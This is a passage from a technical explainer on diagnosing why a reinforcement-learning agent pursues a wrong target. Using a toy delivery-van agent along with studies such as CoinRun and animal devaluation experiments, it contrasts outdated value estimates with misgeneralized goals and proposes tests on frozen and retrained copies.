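Here s′ is the situation that follows action a in situation s, and the maximum is the best stored value there (zero if the trip is over). The formula reverses the Q-learning rule to find the reward for which the stored values would be exactly right. If the agent stores 10 for turning north and 10 for entering A, then R′ is 10 − 10 = 0 for turning north and 10 for entering A. The outdated values are therefore exactly right for an agent rewarded for A itself. After one unrewarded trip, the stored values are 10 and 8, so R′ becomes 2 for turning north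 and 8 for entering A, which is a strange reward but fits the agent's choices just as well.

The match holds only while the surroundings stay the same. If the roads change, an agent that plans from R′ can work out a new route, but the table still holds values for the old one.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

Even an agent that certainly maximizes some reward does not reveal which one. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra payments that designers add to speed up learning, a practice known as reward shaping. They give each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pay the agent for each move from s to s′:

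F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, and is 1 in the depot example. If the north road has a potential of 6 and every other situation has 0, turning north earns 6. Entering A subtracts 6, so the reward there falls from 10 to 4. The trip still earns 10 in total, and going to A is still best. The agent's choices therefore can't show whether it is rewarded for the road or for the depot.

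Ng and colleagues proved that shaping of this form never changes which policies are best. Apart from rescaling the reward, it is the only change guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) later gave the full set of reward changes that preserve them.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that an agent that starts with the potentials in its value table makes the same learning updates as an agent that receives the shaping rewards. Suppose one depot agent starts with a stored value of 10 for entering A and 0 for turning north. Another starts with 0 for both, but receives a shaping reward of 10 for turning north and −10 for entering A. Each makes one trip to A, which brings no other reward, with α = 0.2. Both raise their estimate for turning north by 2 and lower their estimate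 for entering A by 2. As long as the two agents have the same experiences and choose by comparing the values of the actions available in each situation, they will continue to choose each action with the same probability.

So even watching an agent learn may not distinguish a stored value from a shaping reward. This equivalence doesn't extend to a steady bonus of 10 for reaching A, because the shaping reward for setting out north is taken back on arrival and the bonus is not. An agent that keeps receiving the bonus has no reason to stop going to A, whereas a stored value of 10 shrinks with unrewarded trips. Watching an agent learn can therefore distinguish an outdated value from a continuing reward for A, although watching the choices of a frozen agent cannot.

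### What more observation can add

Working out an agent's reward from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why the answer is not unique. The first, which they call representational unidentifiability, is harmless. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four situations lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The second, experimental unidentifiability, arises when behaviour in the observed situations can't distinguish two rewards that would lead to different choices elsewhere. As long as every parcel lies at A, for example, behaviour can't distinguish a reward for parcels from a reward for reaching A.

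Amin and Singh prove that an investigator who can freely choose the environments needs only a few of them to remove the second problem. But their proof assumes that the agent behaves optimally for one fixed reward in every environment, which an agent that relies on last year's estimates doesn't do.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, by which they mean whatever turns a reward into choices, however badly. Each of the following pairs sends the depot agent to A:

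- a reward for reaching A, and a planner that maximizes it
- a reward for parcels that still pay, and a planner that relies on figures from before payments ended
- no reward for anything, and a planner that always outputs "go to A"
- a penalty for reaching A, and a planner that picks the worst available action.

The top pair resembles goal misgeneralization, and the one below it resembles an outdated value. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward fits any behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Observing the agent in more environments may not help. They argue that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help either, because absurd pairs like the last two are among the simplest.

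They were writing about humans, for whom nobody has training records. With an artificial agent, the investigator can use such records to learn things that watching it drive to A would not reveal. The training code shows that rewarded actions became more frequent, which makes the last two pairs implausible. A dated record of rewards can show whether the old figures were once right.

Prediction has a similar limit even if the goal is known. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe an AI system that chooses treatments and correctly predicts their effects on its present patients. Doctors consider using it for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure constant. Two internal models fit everything the system has done so far but lead to opposite treatments for the new patients. Bellot and colleagues derive bounds on what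 such an agent might do, and an observer can generally rule out more when the new condition was common in the data. A record of how often each situation occurred therefore helps with prediction as well as diagnosis.

### Reading the critic in CoinRun

The value estimates themselves seem a more direct source, and Langosco and colleagues examined them in CoinRun, an arcade-style game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent earns a reward of 10 for touching the coin, which ends the episode, and nothing for anything else. The coin was usually at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, but in the test levels it was at a random place that the agent could reach.

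Langosco and colleagues counted failures of skill, where the agent died or got stuck on ordinary levels, separately from misgeneralization, where it missed the coin on a changed level and ran to the end. They also worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would hit it by accident. The trained agent hit it somewhat more often than that, so it had not ignored the coin entirely.

Running to the end of the level is consistent with at least two proxies, "move right" and "move to the wall". To find out what raised the critic's value estimates, researchers compared its output on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

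They then made the end wall permeable. The actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, although the critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. If the actor had been following those values, it would have stopped at the wall or turned back to it. Instead of learning to pursue the coin, the critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right.

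### What a wrong value reading means

A critic can expect reward where there is none even if the reward never changed, as with the coin in CoinRun, so this error alone doesn't prove that a learned value is outdated. The reward did change in an experiment by Wan and colleagues, who gave DreamerV2, an agent that plans with a learned model, control of a simulated two-jointed arm. It could hold the tip of the arm over either of two targets, with the same rewards as in their grid world. After they cut the reward at the first target from 4 to 1, the model's predicted reward there stayed above 1 because the replay buffer still held old data. The prediction was still too high after a further phase of training in which the arm could start anywhere.

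Both readings are overestimates, and telling which one is outdated requires the training history. For the outdated value, a higher prediction was correct for the same target before the reward was cut. In CoinRun, a wall with a coin beside it still yields a reward of 10, but a bare wall never yielded any, so predicting a reward there was never correct.

Changing one feature of the input, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin, shows what a value depends on. An investigator could show the depot agent pictures of A with and without a parcel. If the parcel made no difference, the agent would have attached the value to the place. But the same could be true of version S, since all its training parcels also lay at A. The comparison shows what the agent values, but not whether that value was once correct.

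An accurate reading can also mislead an investigator who checks only the suspect target. When Wan and colleagues emptied DreamerV2's replay buffer at the moment of the change and refilled it with random behaviour, the agent's prediction for the first target became correct. But its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong, because it had no recent experience there and had forgotten what it knew, and it still failed to adapt.

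Disagreement between the actor and critic is less surprising given what each has to learn. Garcin and McInroe (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that when the two have separate networks, the actor's tends to pick out information relevant to choosing actions, while the critic's specializes in value and in how the environment changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that even when they share a network, the shared features may become good for predicting value but poor for improving the policy if the critic's training dominates.

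A reading therefore counts for most when the number actually picks the action, as Q(A) does in the depot agent.

### Looking for goals inside the network

Researchers have also searched for goals in the policy itself, with the clearest results coming from small policies. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. A reader could see from the tree, before running any test, that the agent had not learned to respond to their positions. Tests with the goal and lava elsewhere confirmed this, as the agent got stuck.

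Reading a neural network's learned values requires indirect methods. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports finding representations of the goal inside a maze-solving agent. Adding a certain pattern to the network's internal activity often drew the agent to the top right corner. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the representation changed the behaviour.

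A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact, such as the goal's position, from a network's internal activity. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used probes and interventions to find plans inside an agent whose training method includes no explicit planning. An investigator therefore can't assume that an agent relies on cached values just because its training method usually produces them. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) likewise recovered subgoals from a frozen network, though with only about 50% accuracy in its deeper layers.

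Probes can also reveal a fault that neither explanation covers. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square on a grid written out as text. They decoded a rough map of the grid from the model's internal activity, including its own position and the goal's. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map, so many of the model's errors may have come from an inaccurate internal map. A depot agent that misreads the site and mistakenly locates the parcel at A would have the same problem, and neither new payoffs nor a better goal would fix it.

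In grids where a key opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The behaviour resembles that of the agents in Keys and Chests, but without a record of how the model learned about keys, their explanation remains a conjecture. They were also less successful at steering the model than at decoding it. Replacing internal activity changed the model's choices only when they did so in all layers at once, so the decoded map may not drive its moves.

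A language model can also contain something like a critic's estimate. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict, before a model had written any of its answer, whether the answer would be correct. The probes needed fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer. Switching off the top 1% in one layer at a time cut accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off randomly chosen neurons left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues call this preliminary, partly because the top neurons may overlap with those that have unusually large activity. The probe learns from whatever reward the investigator supplies, so it can show that the model has information about that reward without showing that the model pursues it.

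*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) reports a failed attempt to identify networks' goals from their weights. Researchers trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and gave the raw weights to a classifier, which could not learn to tell which task each network had been trained on. They conclude that many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, but acknowledge that the failure may be due to the classifier. Reading raw weights is also harder than reading a network's activity while the agent works.

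Researchers often test interpretability tools in auditing games, in which they plant a hidden behaviour in a model and see whether a tool helps an auditor find it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that the results depend strongly on how the model was trained to have the behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that success with planted behaviours may not carry over to those that arise naturally. A fair test of whether a tool can tell an outdated value from a misgeneralized goal would need two agents that make the same wrong choice, one from each cause. None of these studies includes such a pair.

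## Tests on an agent that is not learning

Watching the depot agent drive to A doesn't show which of the two versions it is, but an investigator can also control where it drives, what news it receives and which roads are open. If the agent's weights stay fixed during these tests, the tests measure what it has already learned. The investigator can also repeat them on identical copies in any order, which isn't possible with rats because a rat gains experience from each test that it carries into the next.

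### Returning to the original sites

The most direct test puts the agent back where it trained and scores it by today's payments:

1. Copy the agent and switch off every kind of learning, including any updates it makes between trips.
2. Place it at the original sites, or in an exact simulation of them, with a parcel at A as before.
3. Record each trip and what it earns under the payment rule now in force.

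Both versions drive to A, where version S earns 0 and version M earns 10.

If the test is run in a simulation, the investigator has to put today's payment rule into it. With the reward code from training still in place, version S earns 10 and looks exactly like version M. A real site may have changed in other ways since training. If nobody leaves parcels at A any more, a trip there is a new situation and doesn't count.

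Payments can also fail for unrelated reasons. If clerical errors leave one parcel in twenty unpaid, a single zero is weak evidence. Independent errors would produce three zeros in a row only once in 8,000 times.

Existing experiments cover the two halves of the prediction separately. Wan and colleagues' caching agent kept returning to its old target for a reduced reward, as an agent with an outdated value should. The CoinRun agent could still earn its full reward on ordinary levels. No known study has put both kinds of agent through the test.

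A zero at the original sites shows that the payoff changed there, but the agent may also have misgeneralized. To check, the investigator can leave A empty and put the parcel at a third depot, C. An agent that drives to C is following the parcel, so it has not mistaken the place for the goal. Driving to A is harder to interpret, because version S may also have attached its value to the place.

### Telling the agent that the payoff has gone

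When nobody can recreate the original sites, the investigator can still use a test that psychologists developed for rats to find out whether the agent's choice depends on a stored value or on working out consequences. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that the standard version comes from Adams and Dickinson.

In a 1981 experiment, Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. They then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea, until the rats ate fewer of them. Comparison rats had both the pellets and the illness, but at separate times, to control for the possibility that illness alone makes a rat less active. In the devaluation test that grew out of this work, the rats return to the lever, and pressing it delivers nothing.

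After moderate training, rats press less for a food that researchers have devalued than for one that is still valuable, so they must know what the lever produces and take the food's current value into account. After extensive training, they keep pressing for the devalued food. De Wit and colleagues call this a habit, which they describe as behaviour that the surroundings trigger automatically.

The rats get no pellets during the test because feedback would let them learn. With pellets, a rat that relied on a stored value would press, taste the food it now dislikes, and lower its estimate. The depot agent has the same problem if its learning is still on. With α = 0.2 it stops going to A after five unrewarded trips, so in a test of twenty trips with feedback it would go to B fifteen times and look flexible. A frozen agent can't learn this way, but its input may still include recent rewards,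 so the investigator should withhold those too.

Some experiments test animals both without the reward and with it. In *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation*, researchers gave rats an hour of unlimited access to one kind of pellet, which temporarily reduced its appeal. The rats then had five minutes with a lever that produced nothing, followed by 25 minutes in which pressing it earned pellets again. The unrewarded period tested whether the rats used what they already knew about the food, and the rewarded period tested how they responded once they received it again.

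For the depot agent, the investigator could make two frozen copies and send one a notice that parcels have stopped paying. The other gets a notice in the same form about letters, which it never carries. Both then choose a depot at a site like those in training, without any payment or report of payment. If only the copy with the parcel notice switches to B, the news about parcels caused the switch, not the arrival of a notice.

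Three kinds of agent would respond as follows:

- A planning agent that had missed the end of payments switches to B, because its model now gives 0 for A and 4 for B. It lacked information.
- An agent that relies on a stored value of 10 for A drives to A as before.
- An agent that pursues A for its own sake also drives to A, however well it plans, because the notice has no bearing on its goal.

Persistence therefore fits both an outdated value and a misgeneralized goal. Switching is more informative because it rules out the possibility that the agent pursues A regardless of what parcels are worth.

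The agent's response can depend on how the notice is worded. A planner may have wrongly learned that reaching A brings reward, with or without a parcel. It would ignore a notice about parcels but could act on a notice that trips to A no longer bring reward. An investigator could send each notice to a separate copy of the agent to get some evidence of what its model connects with reward.

An agent that can't take in notices at all will also keep going to A. De Wit and colleagues guarded against the human equivalent by asking participants afterwards how sure they had been, on a scale from 0 to 100, that the devalued outcome would no longer follow. With the depot agent, the investigator could first send a notice that the northern road is closed and see whether it takes another road. If the agent ignores that as well, its reaction to the parcel notice is no evidence either way. (Language models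 can read the notice as ordinary text, but their designs need further controls.)

### Partial planning and updates between trips

The notice may affect only part of how an agent chooses. *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Kool, Cushman and Gershman, 2018) describes people who appeared to plan as far as the second step of a three-step task and to use stored values for the third. Under time pressure, they relied on stored values for both steps.

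An investigator can look for this pattern by starting the depot agent at several distances from A. Suppose the agent plans one step ahead and uses stored values for everything beyond that. At the entrance to A, it turns away because of the notice. From the garage, its planning doesn't reach A, so it relies on the outdated 10 and still drives north. It may even drive back and forth, as Wan and colleagues' simple planning agents did after only some of their estimates had changed.

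Updates between trips can cause the opposite error. Kool and colleagues also describe experiments in which people learned a two-step task in separate pieces, then changed their first-step preference without practising that step again. A short rest before the final test made this change larger. This fits a theory in which people simulate experience while idle and use it to update their stored values. An artificial agent that does the same could receive the notice, revise Q(A) overnight and drive to B in the morning. It would pass the devaluation test even though it was still choosing by a stored value, so the investigator has to switch off background updates as well.

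Many agents probably fall between pure caching and pure planning. *Bad habits–good goals?*, a meta-analysis on habits and alcoholism, likewise places human responses on a continuum between habitual and goal-directed control. Kool and colleagues describe models that combine the two estimates of an action with a weight, w. After the notice, the value of A for such an agent would be

w × 10 + (1 − w) × 0 = 10w

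where 10 is the stored estimate and 0 is the planned one. If the other depot has always paid 4, both estimates for it are 4, and the agent drives to A whenever w is greater than 0.4. If the alternative has always paid 7, the agent drives to A only when w is greater than 0.7. An agent that prefers A to the depot paying 4 but not to the one paying 7 therefore has a weight between the two. A single choice would have classed it as either a creature of habit or a planner, depending on which alternative the investigator happened to offer.

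### Attempts to produce habits in people

De Wit and colleagues tried five times to show that long practice makes people insensitive to devaluation, as it seems to do in rats, and failed each time.

In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid electric shocks. A white rectangle on the left of a screen warned of a shock to the left wrist unless the student pressed the left pedal in time, and the right side worked the same way. A rectangle in the middle was safe. Of the students, 36 had two training trials with each signal and the other 38 had 33 trials with each. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students it would receive no more shocks. Nobody received a shock in the nine test trials, although the students still expected them on the other wrist. If practice had built a habit, the students with more training should have pressed the pedal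 for the disconnected wrist more often, but extensive training did not have this effect.

A version with loud noises instead of shocks also failed to show the effect, as did a task in which participants had to stop responding for outcomes that no longer counted. De Wit and colleagues also tried twice to repeat the one human study that had found the effect. In that study, people who practised for three days to earn snacks were less sensitive to devaluation than people who practised for one day.

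Some of these training periods were short compared with the years that everyday habits can take to form. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, a later study that used a phone game, reports that longer training did reduce sensitivity to devaluation. But the more engaged players, who got more practice and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. An exploratory analysis also linked learning from stored values to goal-directed behaviour, although the usual theory links such learning to habit.

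Despite these results, the logic of the test still holds for artificial agents, whose designers can check directly whether a stored number determines the action. But the results make it risky to infer a stored value from persistence alone. De Wit and colleagues point out that a person may fail the test because of a strong habit or because of weak goal-directed control. Likewise, the depot agent may drive to A after the notice because its planner is faulty. Its stored value would then be a fallback, and the investigator would have to repair both the planner and the value.

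Another objection is that habits may not involve values at all. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, started from computational models in which repeating an action strengthens the habit, whatever the action earns. They varied how often people made a response separately from how much it was worth. More frequent choices during training produced stronger habits at test, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

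An artificial agent can persist in the same way. Suppose developers train a van to copy a human driver who went to A on 95% of trips. The van learns to go to A because the driver usually did, and it may not store any estimate of reward. In that case, its behaviour still goes out of date when payments end, but it has no stale value in the strict sense, so there is no reward estimate to correct.

Choices between familiar options can help to identify an agent that goes by repetition rather than value. Suppose the training record shows many visits to a depot with a reward of 4 and few visits to one with a reward of 10. If both are equally easy to reach, an agent that goes by value should choose the depot with the higher reward, while an agent that goes by repetition should choose the one it visited more often. Nebe and colleagues separated frequency from value for the same reason.

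### An agent that could observe its losses

Instead of giving a frozen agent a notice, the investigator can let it observe its own falling reward. Shah and colleagues' Cultural Transmission agent had learned to visit coloured spheres by following an expert. It could observe its falling reward and still followed a misleading partner.

Two rules would have earned the same reward throughout training with the expert:

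- Follow the partner.
- Follow the partner as long as doing so earns reward.

The misleading partner made it possible to tell the two rules apart. The agent kept following it after reward had fallen, which fits the simpler rule of following the partner. Following an expert would still have earned reward, so the learned value was not outdated and this is goal misgeneralization.

The agent's first mistake is weaker evidence than the later ones. If nothing about the new partner's appearance or early movements distinguished it from good partners, no rule based on the agent's observations could have avoided the first loss without also abandoning good partners. After that loss, an agent pursuing the intended goal could have used what it observed to try another order. An investigator should therefore look mainly at what an agent does after it has observed the evidence.

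The corresponding depot test would put the last ten earnings into the agent's input, if it had that input during training. A frozen agent that had trained with changing payments might switch to B after several zeros, without any change to its weights. But if every trip to A had paid in training, the agent would have had no chance to learn what a run of zeros means, so both version S and version M could ignore it. The test shows whether the agent can use feedback, which matters for choosing a remedy, but an agent that keeps going to A could be either version.

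### Closing one road and opening another

An agent may pursue a destination or merely repeat the actions that used to lead there. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) use the example of a professor who walks to the door he has used for years, although he knows that builders have closed it. When he reaches the barrier, he turns towards another, open door. Habit takes him along the old path, but he also has a goal and finds another way to achieve it.

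The same kind of obstacle distinguishes two agents that make identical choices on familiar roads. One uses a table of learned values, with 10 for turning north and 4 for turning south. The other plans its route and wants to reach A. The investigator closes the northern road and opens an eastern one that also leads to A. The table has no learned value for turning east, so if new entries start at 0, the first agent turns south to B. The planning agent turns east and reaches A.

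A gentler test is to open a shortcut and leave the old road in place. An agent that repeats its old turns will ignore the shortcut, while one that plans will take it if the saving matters. The permeable wall in CoinRun similarly opened a path past the point where the actor's run used to end.

Success on a new road doesn't prove that an agent plans. A network trained on thousands of road layouts may react sensibly to a new one without working out the consequences of each turn, so the test is most useful when the detour differs from anything in the training record. An investigator should also check that the agent can see the new road, because an agent that overlooks it would behave the same way as one that relies on an old route.

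If the agent finds a detour to A after a parcel notice, it is unlikely to be following a simple habit of turning north. But the detour doesn't establish that its goal has misgeneralized, because the agent could plan the route while relying on a stored value for the destination.

### News about rewards and news about roads

Carvalho and colleagues explain that the successor representation, which stores predictions and rewards separately, lies between stored values and full planning. An investigator can find out which kind of information an agent can use by changing the payoff in one test and the routes in another.

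Suppose the depot agent has learned that turning north leads to A and turning south leads to B. Its stored prediction for turning north is 1 visit to A and 0 to B, and the rewards are 10 and 4. It calculates

1 × 10 + 0 × 4 = 10

for turning north, and 4 for turning south. If news arrives that parcels at A have stopped paying, the agent replaces 10 with 0 and turns south. In a separate test, parcels still pay but the two roads have exchanged destinations. The agent's stored prediction still links north with A, so it turns north and arrives at B.

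The table compares this agent with three others. Each receives the news before it sets out, and none can learn from the trip.

| How the agent chooses | Parcels at A no longer pay | Parcels still pay, but the roads have exchanged destinations |
|---|---|---|
| By a stored value for each turn | North, to A | North, now to B |
| By stored predictions of where each turn leads, with separate rewards | South, to B | North, now to B |
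| By planning for reward | South, to B | South, now to A |
| By planning to reach A itself | North, to A | South, now to A |

Experiments suggest that people use a mixture of these methods. In one, 58 participants learned two routes through a series of pictures, each ending in a reward. They then saw only the later parts of the routes, where the researchers had swapped the final rewards in some games and the connections to the final pictures in others. Either change reversed which starting point was better. The researchers then asked participants which starting point they preferred, without letting them retry either one first.

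An agent relying only on stored values would not have changed its preference when either the rewards or the connections changed, and a perfect planner would have changed it equally in both cases. Participants changed their preferences in both cases, but more when the rewards had changed. They also took longer to answer after a change in the connections. Stored predictions together with some planning would produce this pattern.

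A planner that learned about rewards faster than about routes might produce it too. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* tested 130 low-risk drinkers on a related task and simulated such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for routes.

A second experiment on the original question provides evidence against this explanation. Participants moved through the rooms of a castle, and in one condition a large new reward changed which door was best in a middle room. The routes stayed the same, so participants only had to learn about the reward, but their old prediction of where they would go from that room was now wrong. Fewer participants corrected their opening move than after a simple change in reward, and slow learning about routes could not explain this difference.

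A frozen artificial agent cannot learn from a second phase of practice, so the investigator has to supply the changes through notices or by editing the agent's model. The results can help locate an outdated component. If the agent responds to news about payment but not about roads, it probably needs new predictions of where its actions lead, and correcting its stored rewards will not be enough.

### A stored value for a goal

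People can choose a goal out of habit and then plan carefully to achieve it. Kool and colleagues give the example of a journalist for whom getting interviews has usually been worthwhile. The journalist can adopt that goal each morning without reconsidering its value, but still has to plan differently to reach a president than to reach a political dissident. Similarly, an agent that ignores the end of payments but finds a new road to A may have chosen A out of habit, even though it appears to want A for itself.

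Cushman and Morris (2015), in *Habitual control of goal selection in humans*, tested this idea with a game in which different actions could lead to the same goal. Participants chose between two actions drawn from a set of four. Each action usually led to either a blue or a red state, but all had the same small chance of leading to a green one.

Suppose a participant chooses action 1, which usually leads to blue, but lands on green and wins a reward. A planner has no reason to value blue more highly, because every action was equally likely to lead to green. If the reward strengthened only the action, the participant should become more likely to repeat action 1, but no more likely to choose action 3, which also usually led to blue. The researchers found that the reward also affected later choices involving action 3, which suggests that participants had attached the reward's value to blue, the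 goal they were aiming for.

A depot agent with this design could store a value of 10 for the goal of reaching A and leave the route to a planner. When parcel payments ended, it would keep choosing A, ignore the notice, and take the eastern road if the northern one was closed. Version M could do the same. The route test would show that both agents pursue a destination, but not whether that destination had once been the right one.

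A later experiment gives some reason not to treat every lasting effect of reward as a fixed goal. In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) asked 86 people to judge moving shapes by colour, shape or direction. A symbol showed which rule to use on each trial. A correct answer had an 85% chance of earning money under one rule and a 15% chance under the other two.

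After a six-minute break, participants continued, knowing they could no longer earn rewards. They were still more accurate and slightly faster with the rule that had been well rewarded. But Ballard and colleagues found no reliable sign that the rule's reward history made it harder to switch to another rule, the kind of inflexibility people usually associate with habits. The experiment also didn't test whether participants would choose the old rule, because the symbol determined which rule they had to use.

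If the agent stores values for whole goals, the investigator has to return to the original sites or work out the old payoffs from the record. Further detours would only add evidence that the agent can reach A.

### Predictions for the depot agent

Most of these predictions follow from the definitions and from how each type of agent chooses. They assume that the agent still has its driving skills and can perceive the change in the test.

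| Test | Version S | Version M | Does it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run at the original sites, scored by today's payments | Goes to A and earns 0 | Goes to A and earns 10 | Yes, although a zero doesn't rule out both faults at once |
| Leave A empty and put the parcel at C | Goes to C if its value belongs to the parcel, or to A if it belongs to the place | Goes to A | Only if the agent goes to C |
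| Announce that parcels no longer pay, then give no feedback | Goes to A if it uses a stored value | Goes to A | No, but switching to B would show that the agent had lacked information |
| Show the agent its run of zeros | Goes to A unless training taught it to respond to falling reward | Goes to A unless training taught it to respond to falling reward | No |
| Close the northern road and open an eastern road to A | Goes to B if its values belong to turns, or takes the new road if it has a stored value for reaching A | Takes the new road if it pursues A as a destination, but may fail if it learned only a sequence of turns | No |

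## Tests that retrain the agent

Tests on a frozen copy show what the agent has already learned. Switching learning back on also shows how the copy responds to new experience. An investigator can continue the agent's training in the environment where it began, train a replacement from scratch, or correct the agent in a few situations and test it in others. As with the frozen copies, the predictions for the depot agent follow from the definitions, and published experiments address only parts of them.

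### Continuing the original training

The investigator puts a copy of the agent back at the original sites, with a parcel at A as before, pays it by today's rule and lets it learn. Suppose the learning rate (the step size α) is 0.1. Version S earns nothing at A, so each visit takes a tenth off its estimate of 10:

9, 8.1, 7.29, 6.56, 5.90, 5.31, 4.78, 4.30, 3.87

After the ninth unrewarded visit to depot A, the agent values A less than depot B, which gives a reward of 4, so it switches to B. In general, the agent's estimate of A's value after n unrewarded visits is 10(1 − α)ⁿ.

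Version M still receives the 10 it predicts at A, so its estimate remains 10 after nine visits, and more visits would not change it.

An agent that can no longer learn would also keep its estimate at 10. To rule this out, the investigator takes another copy to the same sites and sets the payment for A to 0. If version M can still learn, it should give up A after nine visits, as version S did. If it doesn't, its steady estimate under today's payments is not evidence of a misgeneralized goal.

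The retraining has to take place at the original sites. At the new sites, where A is empty, version M also earns 0, and its estimate for A falls along the same curve as version S's. An investigator who retrained it there would see a quick recovery and could easily conclude that the value was outdated. The retraining would also harm version M's performance back at the original sites. Because it stores only one number per depot, it would drive to B for 4 and leave a parcel worth 10 at A.

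Scoring a frozen copy at the original sites shows whether A gives a reward of 0 or 10 there. Continued training also tests whether the value estimate controls the choice. If Q(A) falls to 3.87 and the copy still drives to A, something else determines the action, as in CoinRun, where the actor ran past the wall even though the critic assigned it a high value. But neither a falling estimate nor a zero in the frozen test rules out a second fault.

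The nearest published experiment is the last phase of the grid-world study by Wan and colleagues. Two planning agents had ended up moving back and forth after training only near the changed target. When training resumed from starting points all over the grid, both learned the best route. Wan and colleagues recommend this phase because it can expose two other causes of failure. An agent may be unable to master the new task whatever it experiences, or its design may slow its learning over time. They do not judge the adaptability of any agent that never mastered the original task.

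### Slow recovery in Tree Gridworld

An agent that learned a misgeneralized goal can still recover during continued training. In Tree Gridworld, a tree-chopping environment from Shah and colleagues, the agent recovered only after a long period of near-zero reward.

The rule for regrowth explains the delay. Each copy of the world is a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees. When n trees are left, the probability that a new one appears is

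r = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

With nine trees standing, r is about 0.29, so a new tree appears every three or four steps. With one tree, r is about 0.09, so one appears about every twelve steps. With none, r is one in a million. The agent was learning in 256 copies of the world at once, but if all of them had been bare, a tree would have appeared somewhere among them only about once in 3,900 steps, which would have given the agent very little to learn from.

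The agent first learned to leave the trees alone when only one to three remained. By the end, it chopped freely only when there were seven or more, and most copies had between six and nine trees. These results come from one randomly chosen run, but Shah and colleagues saw the same pattern with other random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a training run). When they set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the trees died out and the agent never recovered.

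In the main experiment, the agent recovered because its own chopping eventually led to situations where chopping fast and chopping sustainably conflicted. Version M has no such situations at its original sites, so its estimate there stays at 10. Before treating a recovery as evidence of an outdated value, an investigator therefore has to check that the retraining included no situations where the two goals conflict. Stopping a test early can also mislead, since anyone who had stopped the main experiment during its long stretch without reward would have concluded that the agent couldn't learn.

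Outdated values may have played some part in Tree Gridworld. Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the true value of a situation depends on what the agent will do next, so it changes whenever the policy changes. A clumsy agent can safely chop one of the last three trees because others will grow before it manages to chop again, but a skilled agent can't. An estimate learned while the agent was clumsy could therefore be out of date even though the rules of the world never changed. Shah and colleagues analysed the agent's choices, not its stored values, so the size of this effect is unknown.

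### Training a fresh copy

A fresh copy is a new agent of the same design that starts from random weights and has none of the original agent's history. The test has three steps:

1. Train the fresh copy at the original sites, with a parcel at A, under today's payments.
2. Freeze it.
3. Send it to the sites where the original agent now fails.

If parcels no longer earn reward, the fresh copy gets no reward at A, so it learns to go to B, both in training and at the test sites. The original agent goes to A only because of its history. If parcels still earn reward, the fresh copy makes the same ambiguous trips as the original did. If it also drives to depot A when the depot is empty, the training data did not determine the goal, and something in the agent's design biases it toward the place rather than the parcel.

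Testing only one fresh copy can mislead the investigator because, as Shah and colleagues note, the goal an agent learns depends partly on chance, including its starting weights. In version M, the copy might happen to learn a goal about parcels and ignore the empty depot, and the investigator would wrongly blame the original agent's history.

The remedy is to train several fresh copies under today's payments and several more under the old ones. In version M the two payment rules are identical, so the two groups should go to A equally often. In version S, only the group that trained under the old payments should go to A. This group can also uncover a double fault. Copies that train under today's payments learn to avoid A, which hides any confusion between the place and the parcel. If copies that train under the old payments drive to A when it is empty, they have learned the place. (The comparison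 by Brown and Young of agents trained on one object with agents trained on two in turn has much the same form.)

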